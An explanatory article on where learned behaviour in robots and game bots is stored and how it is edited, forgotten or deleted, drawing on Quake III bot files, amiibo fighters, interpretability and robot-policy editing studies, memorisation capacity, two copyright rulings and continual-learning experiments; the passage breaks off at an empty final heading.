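# How learned behaviour in robots and game AI is stored, kept, moved and removed

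## How does a learned behaviour differ from an installed file?

A programmer can write the behaviour of a robot or game-playing program as instructions, or a training procedure can adjust a large set of numbers until the system does what its developers want. The numbers are saved in a file, so people tend to talk about installing, updating or deleting a learned skill as they would software. This comparison suits the file as a whole but fits poorly for any single behaviour inside it, and much of the confusion about whether machines "keep" what they learned comes from mixing up the file and the behaviour.

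To pick up a cup, a robot arm has to turn a camera image, which is a grid of numbers, into a much shorter list of numbers that specify how its joints move. The function that turns what the arm observes into what it does is called its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. If the parameters change, the same image produces a different movement.

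To train the arm, an operator might guide it through the task two hundred times while a computer records the images and the movements. These recordings are the training data, and training a policy to copy demonstrated actions is imitation learning. In a single training step, the training program feeds a few recorded images through the network, compares the movements that come out with the operator's, and condenses the difference into one number, the loss L. It then works out for every parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and shifts each one a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

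θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters together, ∇L is the list of slopes and η is a small step size. The program repeats this update many thousands of times. If training goes well, the arm can also handle cups in positions that no demonstration covered.

A game agent often has no demonstrator. PC Gamer's *Quake 3 bots play 450,000 games of Capture the Flag* describes agents that Google's DeepMind trained on a stripped-down version of the shooter Quake III Arena. The agents worked from the screen image, and their training data were their own games, about 450,000 of five minutes each, or about 37,500 hours. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and training shifts the parameters towards actions that scored higher.

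The training program periodically saves all the network's parameters to disk in a file called a checkpoint, which records the network at that moment. The file's size depends on the number of parameters. OpenAI Five, which played the strategy game Dota 2, had about 159 million parameters, which would take up about 636 MB at 4 bytes each.

### The container and its contents

A checkpoint is stored as an ordinary file. An engineer can copy it bit for bit onto a thousand robot arms, compare checksums (short values computed from a file's contents) to confirm that the copies match, delete it, and restore it from a backup. As long as the storage medium stays intact, the stored numbers do not change with time or disuse. A frozen model, whose parameters do not change during use, will compute the same response to the same image in ten years as it does today. If a later version performs poorly, the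 operator can put the earlier one back into use, which is called a rollback.

An engineer who opens the arm's checkpoint finds tables of numbers, labelled at most by the part of the network they belong to. There is no entry for grasping a handle or for slowing down near a person. Many behaviours share the same parameters, so the engineer cannot remove one by deleting a line.

In Quake III Arena (id Software, 1999), by contrast, a behaviour of the computer-controlled opponents, or bots, can be traced to a specific stored value. Van Waveren (2001), who wrote the bots, documents them in *The Quake III Arena Bot*. Each bot has a list of named traits, most of them values between 0 and 1, such as "jumper", "croucher" and "camper" (the tendency to lie in wait in one place). Lowering the "camper" value makes the bot camp less.

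The bot uses whichever weapon scores highest, and the scoring rules are just as easy to inspect. The entry for the lightning gun gives a score of zero if the bot does not have the gun, or if the enemy is well beyond its range of 768 units. Otherwise the score rises with the ammunition, from 70 at 50 units of ammunition to 80 at 200. Someone can make a bot avoid the lightning gun by setting a few numbers in that entry to zero.

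Van Waveren considered neural networks for this job but rejected them because training them needed more complex algorithms and they would often take more memory. He also objected that a network is "much like a black box" because it is hard to see which rules it implements, whereas a person can find a rule in his files and adjust it. He acknowledged that networks can solve problems for which nobody can write down a procedure. Recognising a cup in a camera image is one such problem. A network that learns to do this has no index showing where each part of the skill is stored.

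### Four places where a system keeps what people taught it

A working robot or game agent usually has more than a network. What its makers and users taught it can be stored in the network's parameters, in saved training data, in an external memory, or in hand-written rules and settings, and deleting it has a different effect in each place. External memory means notes, logs or records that the system writes outside its parameters and reads back later, such as a household robot's list of where the cups go. The speed limit on a robot's arm and the "camper" value are both settings.

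| What someone deletes | What happens to the system |
|---|---|
| Parameters (the checkpoint in use) | It loses the skill, along with every other skill in the same network. Other copies of the checkpoint still work. |
| Stored training data | A frozen model acts exactly as before. Its developers lose material for retraining it and for checking what it learned from. |
| External memory | It loses the recorded facts or instructions and keeps the skills in its parameters. |
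| Hand-written rules or settings | The rule stops applying, or a default takes its place. Learned behaviour stays, including any that the rule held in check. |

The second row tends to surprise people. Wiping the recordings from a trained arm may be sensible for privacy, but the arm will still pick up cups in the same way.

Whether a file counts as external memory depends on how the system uses it, not on the type of file. If a robot arm looks up old demonstrations while it is running and imitates the closest match, those recordings are external memory, and deleting them changes what the arm does. Predicting the effect of a deletion therefore requires knowing which files the system reads while it works and which it needed only during training.

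### The Quake III bots that were said to have learned peace

In a widely repeated story about the same game, bots seemed to have learned to stop fighting. According to press reports in 2013, a player set up a Quake III Arena server in 2007 with 16 bots fighting each other, forgot about it, and came back four years later to find them standing still. They turned to face him as he walked around, and when he fired at one, they ran for the nearest weapons and killed him. PCR's *Quake 3 Arena bots evolve to live in harmony* adds that the server then crashed. It also reports that each bot had a 512 MB file of what it had supposedly learned, 8 GB in all, which made the episode look like learning. The story came from a thread on the message board 4chan, which HuffPost UK's *'Quake 3 Arena' Bots Evolve World Peace After Four-Year War* dates to 2011. PCR allowed that it could all be a hoax.

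In *Did AI robots from Quake III Arena video game bring about world peace?*, Crookes (2013) asked Graeme Devine, whom he introduces as the game's designer, about the bots' supposed peace. Devine thought that bots might eventually just stand around, "probably due to a float error", and suggested that they had gone blind rather than made peace. Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so the smallest possible step gets larger as the number grows.

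The mechanism is plausible. The version of the bot code that Debian distributes for OpenArena, a free game built on the released engine, stores the time in seconds as a floating-point number. By calculation, such a clock in the usual 32-bit format advances in quarter-second steps after about 24 days, while the code normally has each bot decide what to do at least five times a second. But the code also receives the time as a whole number of milliseconds, which overflows a signed 32-bit integer after just under 25 days, so four years of unbroken play looks doubtful whatever the bots were doing.

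Devine was guessing, and he had not written the bots that shipped. Sanglard recounts in *Quake 3 Source Code Review* that van Waveren, known as Mr Elusive, got the job after earlier work on the bots had gone badly. Van Waveren's documentation is better evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the story.

The editing manual by Mr Elusive (2000) lists the files that make up a bot. There are four, plus a short definition through which the game finds them:

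- the traits, such as aggression, aim and reaction time;
- the lines the bot uses to start a chat;
- the weapon weights, which govern the choice of weapon;
- the item weights, which govern what the bot goes to pick up.

"Weights" here means preferences that a person can read, like the lightning gun entry, not the weights of a neural network. Settings also determine the difficulty level. Mr Elusive explains that each bot has separate traits for skill levels 1, 4 and 5, and that the game interpolates levels 2 and 3. The bots also need data about each map, which the developers calculated in advance.

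None of the four files changed in ordinary play. Van Waveren states that the characters are fixed and that a given bot will have the same style and skill every time someone chooses it. The bots also had no neural network, contrary to a guess from Twitter that Crookes repeats. In the Debian version, the game loads a bot's traits, weights and chat lines when the bot enters, and keeps very little when it leaves. If the bot is kept through a restart, the code carries over 17 numbers describing its last goal.

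The bots did accumulate some knowledge while the game ran, but only about routes through the map. They calculated routes as they needed them and kept the travel times in memory. Van Waveren puts the total for a map of 5,000 areas at a little over 700,000 travel times if the map divides well. At 4 bytes each, that would work out to under 3 MB.

The more interesting exception is a breeding routine. To balance the bots' preferences, van Waveren describes letting perhaps ten of them fight duels, ranking them, replacing the values of a low-ranked bot with the average of two high-ranked ones, adding small random changes, and repeating. Code for this form of learning survives in the Debian version, but it alters only the item weights, and an operator has to switch it on, which forces the server into one-against-one tournaments. A redistributed copy of id Software's *be_ai_goal.c* (2005) still contains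 the function for saving the bred values, but the line that writes them to disk is disabled, so in that version they would have been lost when the server stopped. The routine also ranks each bot by twice its kills minus its deaths, so running it for four years would have selected against pacifist bots.

If the 512 MB files existed, they were not the standard game's bot files. Van Waveren had to keep the total memory used by all the bots in a game to a few megabytes, and the claimed 8 GB is at least a thousand times that. At 4 bytes per number, a 512 MB file would hold 128 million parameters, nearly as many as OpenAI Five had.

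A modified game could in principle have contained bots that learn. Gerrits trained neural networks to control teams of Quake III bots and reported that they did better than the engine's own rules. But neither PCR nor Crookes mentions such a modification. Someone's bots may have stood still, and an ordinary fault would be enough to explain that. The attack on the returning player doesn't require learning either, because "vengefulness" is one of the traits in the file.

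### Trained fighters on a plastic figure

Nintendo's amiibo figures are a better example of game behaviour that changes through play and then moves from one machine to another. An amiibo is a small character figure that a console can read by touch. In the fighting game Super Smash Bros. for Wii U, it adds a computer-controlled fighter, called a "figure player", to the match. According to Nintendo's *amiibo* page, the fighter gains levels with use, up to a maximum of 50, which improve its attack and defence. It also picks up tactics from strong opponents, and Nintendo gives no maximum for this.

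According to *Figure Player*, a fan-maintained page on SmashWiki, the game saves the fighter's playing style to the figure, and the owner can load it into any copy of the game, even one in which that character is still locked. A figure player that repeatedly faces an opponent who stays at a distance and shoots will start to do the same, and this learning continues after level 50. The fighter also adapts within a single match, dodging and rolling more against an aggressive opponent, and high-level fighters adjust faster.

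The next game in the series, Super Smash Bros. Ultimate, accepts a trained figure but converts it. According to SmashWiki, a level 50 fighter becomes level 12, and the converted data no longer work in the older game. The owner can also clear the data and start again, or turn learning off in Ultimate, which makes the fighter a frozen model in the sense above. In ordinary use, the owner cannot restore an earlier version. An engineer who converts a checkpoint keeps the original, but this conversion replaces the only copy.

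It is not clear how the figure records a fighting style. The figure stores a name, a costume and the results of the owner's customisation, and according to SmashWiki it also stores the style in some form. Nintendo's page does not describe the format or explain whether the learned part consists of network parameters, counts of past moves or settings for a script. SmashWiki describes the fighters as running on an "if-then" script. If that is right, the game probably contains the rules and the figure stores only values that adjust them, much as a trait file does for a Quake bot. This would fit with the figure working in every copy of one game and needing conversion for the next, but the explanation relies on what fans have observed.

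A figure player's level mainly measures strength, so the drop from level 50 to level 12 does not show how much of the training survives. In Ultimate, the damage a figure player deals rises linearly from 0.9 times the normal amount at level 1 to 1.3 times at level 50, which works out to about 0.99 times for a newly converted fighter at level 12. Neither Nintendo's page nor SmashWiki covers whether the fighter still fights in the style its owner taught it.

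## Where in a network is a learned behaviour stored?

A controller with only two weights can show why a learned behaviour usually has no separate location in a network. It receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. Both weights start at 0. Each training step computes the error (output minus target) and replaces each weight w with w − 0.1·error·x, where x is the input that w multiplies. This is the update rule given earlier, with a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss.

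In task A the input is (1, 1) and the target is 1. The controller first outputs 0, so the error is −1 and both weights rise by 0.1. The output is then 0.2, the error is −0.8, and the next step adds 0.08 to each weight. Every step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights approach (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1.

In task B the input is (1, 0) and the target is 0. The controller outputs 0.5, which is too high, so training lowers w1 towards 0. The other weight stays the same because its input is 0, which makes its update 0 at every step.

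| Training so far | w1 | w2 | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on B has halved the output on A. The output on A depends on the sum of the two weights, and B required a different value for one of them. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 1) would get both right, but training on B never changes w2. Researchers call the sharp loss of an old skill through new training catastrophic forgetting, and this is a mild case.

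If the controller had trained on B alone, the error would have been 0 from the start and the weights would have stayed at (0, 0). The 0.5 in w2 is therefore what remains of A, and it makes A faster to relearn. Each training step on A multiplies the error by 0.8, so bringing the error below 0.05 takes 14 steps from zero weights but only 11 from (0, 0.5).

Nobody could recognise this remnant from the checkpoint alone, though, because a controller that had only learned to output 0.5 for the input (0, 1) would end up with the same weights, (0, 0.5).

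### More features than neurons

Skills still share weights in a large network, even though it has far more of them. A network computes in layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The positions in the new list are the layer's neurons, and the numbers in them are activations. The activations change with each camera image, while the weights stay the same.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why neurons are shared in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a model that has already learned from images and text. VLAs take camera images and an instruction and output movements. They represent far more quantities than a layer has neurons, so each neuron mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several neurons. This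 is usually called superposition.

Two neurons can represent three quantities if only one is present at a time. The neurons' activations mark a point on a plane. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but three fit if they are 120 degrees apart, one for each quantity. The direction of the point then shows which quantity is present. If two are present together, they interfere. With a thousand neurons, a very large number of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another, so the interference stays small as long as few quantities are present at once.

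To separate the quantities again, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them. Researchers then look at which situations switch a feature on. To check that the policy uses the feature, they hold it at a high value while the policy runs, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes.

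A feature found this way describes something the network computes at one point. An engineer couldn't cut it out as a set of weights, because weights in all the earlier layers help to produce it and also help to produce other features. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where someone can find and delete a single entry.

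### Finding a fact and changing it

That leaves open whether an item has at least a rough location, and whether knowing that location would help someone change the item. The most direct test comes from language models, where the item can be a single fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

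The researchers located the facts by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent the Space Needle lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then rerun the noisy prompt, but copy in the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run. If much of the probability returns, those layers carry the fact.

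The main method used to change a fact was ROME, which calculates a small change to one table of weights in one layer. After such an edit, the model might place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

Where tracing had found a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its change, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

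Those two percentages are a little less striking because ROME scored above 96% on average in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

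They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, while an edit to another layer can override what those layers contribute. They tested short factual prompts on two models, neither larger than GPT-J. They warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, and a robot's learned grasp could well be one of those kinds.

### Looking for skills in robot policies

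Many VLAs used to control robots have a vision-language part, which processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert, which generates the movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found evidence that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert produces the movement. The evidence was clearest in a small model called SmolVLA.

Other researchers have looked within these parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal directions in the VLAs Pi0 and OpenVLA that relate to how fast and which way a robot moves. They used these directions to change what a robot did, both in simulation and on a physical arm. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports that in three VLAs, the position of a target object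 reaches the action expert through a band of one to three middle-to-late layers. In one of the three, MolmoBot, keeping only these layers cut the computation by 33%, and the robot succeeded about as often as before.

These results narrow down where certain information travels, but they do not show that any single skill is stored in its own place. Grant and colleagues removed features one at a time in five VLAs and found no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, which suggests that several features carry the same concept. The models differed greatly, however. In most layers of the action expert of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, at least 40% of the removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. In three of the other models, fewer than 10% did so in almost every layer.

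### Repairs that work without finding the skill

An engineer can sometimes change what a robot does without knowing where the original behaviour is stored. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) of Siemens had an AI agent repair recurring failures of the robot model π0.5 by editing its weights directly. In one of these failures, the gripper stopped a few centimetres above a bell.

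The agent surveyed 73,728 neurons in the action expert and found six that were almost never active. It rewired two of them to respond to the stuck position and add a small downward movement. On 300 new simulated scenes, success rose from 87.3% to 96.7%. When the researchers reversed the correction so that it lifted the gripper, the number of successes on the first 100 scenes fell from 91 to 64, so the correction was responsible for the improvement.

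Three of five such repairs worked, and those three changed about 6,000 of the model's 3.35 billion parameters, or 0.0002%. The agent added a correction on nearly unused neurons and did not remove the old behaviour from wherever it was stored, so this count does not show how many parameters store the behaviour of reaching for a bell.

Where an edit is made can still matter a lot. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) worked on a π0.5 policy that, when told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", grasped the cube but let go before reaching the bowl. When they put the words "in the bowl" next to the cube as well, the same weights succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 3 of 32 with the original wording. The policy could already carry the cube, and the failure came from how it processed the instruction.

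They recorded the activations under the clearer wording and calculated, without further training, a weight change that would produce the same activations under the original wording. For each layer, K is a table of the activations under the original wording, and V is a table of the differences the clearer wording makes. The calculation finds a small weight change ΔW such that K·ΔW ≈ V. On 128 starting positions that they had not used to develop the edit, the number of successes rose from 27 to 106.

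Abbas and Seraj then built the same correction into different parts of the policy and compared the results on 64 new starts:

| Where the change was made | Successes out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 |
| Vision-language part | 55 |
| Action expert | 20 |
| Both of these parts | 43 |
| Final output layer | 0 |

When applied later in the network, the correction affected decisions it was not meant to change. At the final layer, it made the gripper close during the first burst of movements in 94% of attempts, before the arm had reached anything. Abbas and Seraj conclude that the correction should be made where the working and failing inputs differ, which in this case was in the processing of the instruction.

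This evidence comes from one main task, and simulated robots give noisy results. When unchanged weights were rerun from the same starts, about a third of the paired outcomes flipped. But a jump from 5 to 55 is far too large to be explained by this noise, and random changes of the same size had no such effect.

This is consistent with the work of Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer mattered greatly. In their experiments, the tracing result for each individual fact did not predict success. Abbas and Seraj instead compared large parts of a network for one instruction, where the cause of failure was known. Knowing which computation goes wrong can therefore help an engineer choose where to intervene, even if it does not show which weights hold the skill.

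### Memorised demonstrations and general skills

A robot can succeed at a task by repeating movements it memorised from particular demonstrations, or by using a general skill that also works for objects in new positions. Both produce the same result in a test that resembles the training data, and both are stored in the same parameters.

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's activations represent a goal or a path by recording them during one task and copying them into the action expert during another, with a different scene and instruction. If the activations represented "pick up the object", the robot should have found the object in the new scene. Instead, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. SmolVLA, which connects its two parts differently, did so in only 52.1%, so not all VLAs follow the recorded path this consistently.

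The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical arm. Copied activations made it carry out the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs. It closed its hand on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. Without copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position. The copied activations were thus tied to fixed places in the workspace, although the policy as a whole could still respond to what the camera showed.

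In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) looked for general and memorised features by measuring how many episodes each feature was active in, how often it switched on within an episode and how long it stayed on. A general feature for grasping switches on briefly whenever the robot grasps something, across many scenes. A memorised feature responds to a few very similar scenes and often stays on for much of the episode.

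The researchers labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a simple classifier to sort the rest. The large majority were memorised sequences from specific demonstrations. Some were general, and steering these had the expected effect in other tasks and scenes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, increased memorisation when the dataset was small. Larger and more varied datasets produced more general features.

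The exact balance depends on the hand labels and on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. A feature could also look memorised only because the event it represents is rare. But the result is consistent with the behaviour of the arm that closed its hand on empty air, and it suggests why a VLA can do well on a standard test and fail when someone moves the objects slightly.

Whether a network has memorised a movement or learned a general skill affects what deleting the behaviour means. A memorised movement comes from particular recordings, so an engineer could in principle delete it by retraining without them. A general skill draws on patterns across many recordings, and Bogen and colleagues point out that removing individual examples cannot target such a pattern.

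One robot's way of recovering from failures was easier to locate in its training data than in its weights. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) traced the behaviour back to that data, and masking about 1.4% of the fine-tuning data visibly changed it.

### How much can the parameters memorise?

A model's parameters can memorise only a limited amount of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates this limit in bits. It treats memorisation as compression, measured by how many fewer bits someone needs to write down an example when they have the model.

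On its own, this definition would also count general ability. A model that can do arithmetic may give the value of 2^100 without having seen it in training. Morris and colleagues therefore use a reference model to represent the general patterns in the data, and subtract whatever it could already compress.

To measure total capacity, they used data with no patterns at all. Each training sequence consisted of 64 symbols picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. A symbol carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, a model that gives a sequence the probability p allows someone to encode it in −log₂ p bits. Whatever is missing from 704 must be in the parameters. For N sequences:

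memorised bits = 704·N − Σ(−log₂ pᵢ)

The researchers trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of such sequences. The number of memorised bits rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits (3.1 MB), while its parameters take up 13.7 MB at 16 bits each. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra space did not hold more memorised data.

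The figure of 3.6 does not apply to all networks. Morris and colleagues regard their measurements as lower bounds because training may not find the best possible weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the figure alongside an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter using made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 from a similar test with random labels on another family of models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of parameters added to an existing language model. These results are all for language models or similar networks, and a robot policy could differ.

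Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual examples until their capacity is full, and only then begin to improve on unseen text. One theory they offer is that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. This would fit the finding of Swann and colleagues that small robot datasets lead to more memorisation, although nobody has yet measured a VLA's capacity in this way.

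Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 TB of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 GB, or 0.05% of that text, so it cannot hold a copy of everything it learned from. It could easily hold some short texts word for word, however, because a song lyric takes up only a kilobyte or two.

### Two judgments on whether a model contains copies

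In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's parameters can count as a copy of the works it was trained on, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, but did not claim that the weights held its photographs.

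Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an "article" under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. But she rejected this part of Getty's claim because she found that Stable Diffusion has never stored or reproduced the works, so it is not an infringing copy.

On 11 November, the Regional Court Munich I ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and that their parameters reflect what they learned from the dataset as a whole.

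The court compared the original lyrics with the chatbot's responses to simple prompts, and found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the parameters contained the lyrics. Storing them only as probability values still counted as reproduction, because European copyright law covers reproduction in any form, and it is enough that people can perceive the work with technical help. The court also found that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies that a developer makes to analyse texts, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

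The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics nearly unchanged, while the London court was considering a model that, as the case was argued, stored none of the works. Both findings fit a network that memorises some examples and learns general patterns from the rest. Under the Munich court's reasoning, nobody has to show which parameters hold a work, as long as the work can be extracted from the model by simple means.

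In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Munich judgment was not yet final when the court announced it, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

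## Do learned skills survive further training?

A robot policy that learns one task after another usually loses the earlier ones unless its developers mix some of the old training data into the new. With enough old data, large pretrained policies have kept nearly all their skills, both in simulation and on physical arms. A skill that seems lost can be recovered with a small fraction of the original training if the old data is still available.

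### From addition sums to self-play

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 5, until it answered all of them correctly. Then they taught it 17 sums involving the number two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. It got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. In another experiment, a network forgot one list of word-like pairs while learning a second, but had no trouble learning both lists together, so the loss came from learning them in sequence.

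This points to a simple remedy, which is to keep some old examples and mix them into the new training. Researchers call this experience replay, and the store of examples is the replay buffer. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, objected that the store would have to grow with the number of tasks. Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects the weights that an old task depends on. When training moves from task A to task B, it minimises

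L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, Fᵢ estimates how much task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back towards its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on sets of ten Atari games. The agent switched between the games and returned to each several times. Scores for each game ran from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC, it learned several, but it did not match ten separate networks each trained on one game.

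One reason may be that the importance estimates were too low in places. When the researchers added noise only where the estimates predicted no effect, the agent's score still changed.

A game agent can also forget while the game stays the same. *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020) starts from the hypothesis that weights suited to one part of a game rarely suit another, although Pong is an exception. In self-play, where an agent trains against itself, the opponent also changes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that mostly plays rock and trains against its latest version will shift to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. Each new version beats the one before it, but the agent doesn't get better overall.

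DeepMind had to deal with this problem in AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. It kept frozen copies of earlier players in a league (Vinyals et al., 2019). The current agent played against itself and these copies, and it played more often against the copies that still beat it. A frozen copy keeps using its old strategy, so an agent that forgets how to beat that strategy starts losing matches and has to relearn it. The league served the same purpose as a replay buffer, except that every match produced new training data.

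### Two measures with opposite signs

To measure forgetting, researchers test a policy on the earlier tasks again after each new one. Let R(j, k) be the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to k, and let K be the number of tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) compares the final score on each task with the score when that task was new:

BWT = 1/(K−1) · Σⱼ [R(j, K) − R(j, j)]

Negative backward transfer (NBT) reverses the subtraction and averages over all later stages, not just the last one:

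NBT = 1/(K−1) · Σⱼ [R(j, j) − average of R(j, k) over k = j+1, …, K]

Both sums run over tasks 1 to K−1, since no training follows the last task. Forgetting makes BWT negative but NBT positive, so a BWT of −0.02 means that performance on old tasks got slightly worse, while an NBT of −0.02 means that it improved slightly.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, provide a small example. They taught a physical arm three tasks in a row, with a small replay buffer, and tested each task 20 times after every stage:

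| Task | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orange onto cutting board | 90% | 75% | 20% |
| 2. Starfruit onto plate | | 95% | 60% |
| 3. Orange into bowl | | | 100% |

For the cutting board, the later scores average 47.5%, a drop of 0.425 from the original 90%. For the starfruit the drop is 0.35, so the NBT is 0.388. BWT uses only the final column, which gives (−0.70 − 0.35)/2 = −0.525. BWT looks worse for the same run because most of the loss came at the end.

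### Ten tasks in simulation

The most detailed study in simulation is *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). It compared two VLAs of about 3 billion parameters, Pi0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with three small policies of 15 to 26 million parameters that had no earlier robot training.

The policies were trained on demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. The benchmark has four suites of ten tasks each. In three of them, the tasks differ mainly in where an object is, which object to pick up or what to do with it. The fourth, LIBERO-10, has more varied scenes and longer tasks, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door.

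Each policy learned the ten tasks of a suite in order. The buffer kept 1,000 frames of every earlier task, about 20% of that task's data, where a frame is one moment of a demonstration with its action. Old and new examples contributed equally to the training. Averaged over the four suites, the results were:

| Policy | Success rate | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.768 | −0.016 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
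| Small diffusion policy | 0.696 | 0.127 |
| Small policy with a vision transformer | 0.508 | 0.193 |
| Small transformer | 0.585 | 0.245 |

The success rates seem to have been measured just after the policy learned each task, because they stay high even in runs where the policy later forgot most of its tasks. Liu and colleagues divide by K instead of K−1 in their formula for NBT, which could make their values up to a tenth smaller.

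The two VLAs forgot almost nothing, but this depended on the buffer. Averaged over the three suites other than LIBERO-10, NBT changed with the number of stored frames as follows:

| Frames kept per earlier task | Pi0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2%) | 0.583 | 0.747 | 0.710 |
| 100 (2%) | 0.117 | 0.184 | 0.463 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.262 |

Pretraining helped most in the middle row. With ten frames, all the policies lost most of what they had learned. The small transformer's loss looks no worse than GR00T's partly because its success rates were lower to begin with. A fall from 90% to 0% counts as 0.90 in the average, while a fall from 40% to 0% counts as only 0.40, even though both skills are completely lost.

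Without replay, Pi0's negative backward transfer (NBT, where higher values mean more forgetting) on the LIBERO-Object suite was 0.696 and GR00T's was 0.752. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) made little difference, with values of 0.608 and 0.766. With replay, NBT in the matching runs was −0.007 and 0.004. Pretrained policies therefore still forget without replay, but they need far less replay data than small policies do.

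However, the comparison between large and small policies does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the policies also differed in how many of their weights were trained. GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen throughout, and most of Pi0 was trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. In the small policies, nearly all the weights were trained.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained Pi0 from random starting weights. With a buffer of 1,000 frames per task, this version also forgot almost nothing, with an NBT of −0.039 over three suites. But its success rate was only 0.655, compared with 0.863 for the pretrained version. Smaller networks trained from scratch forgot more, so size seems to help as well. With a large buffer, the clear benefit of pretraining was that the model learned the new tasks better.

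### How quickly a lost skill comes back

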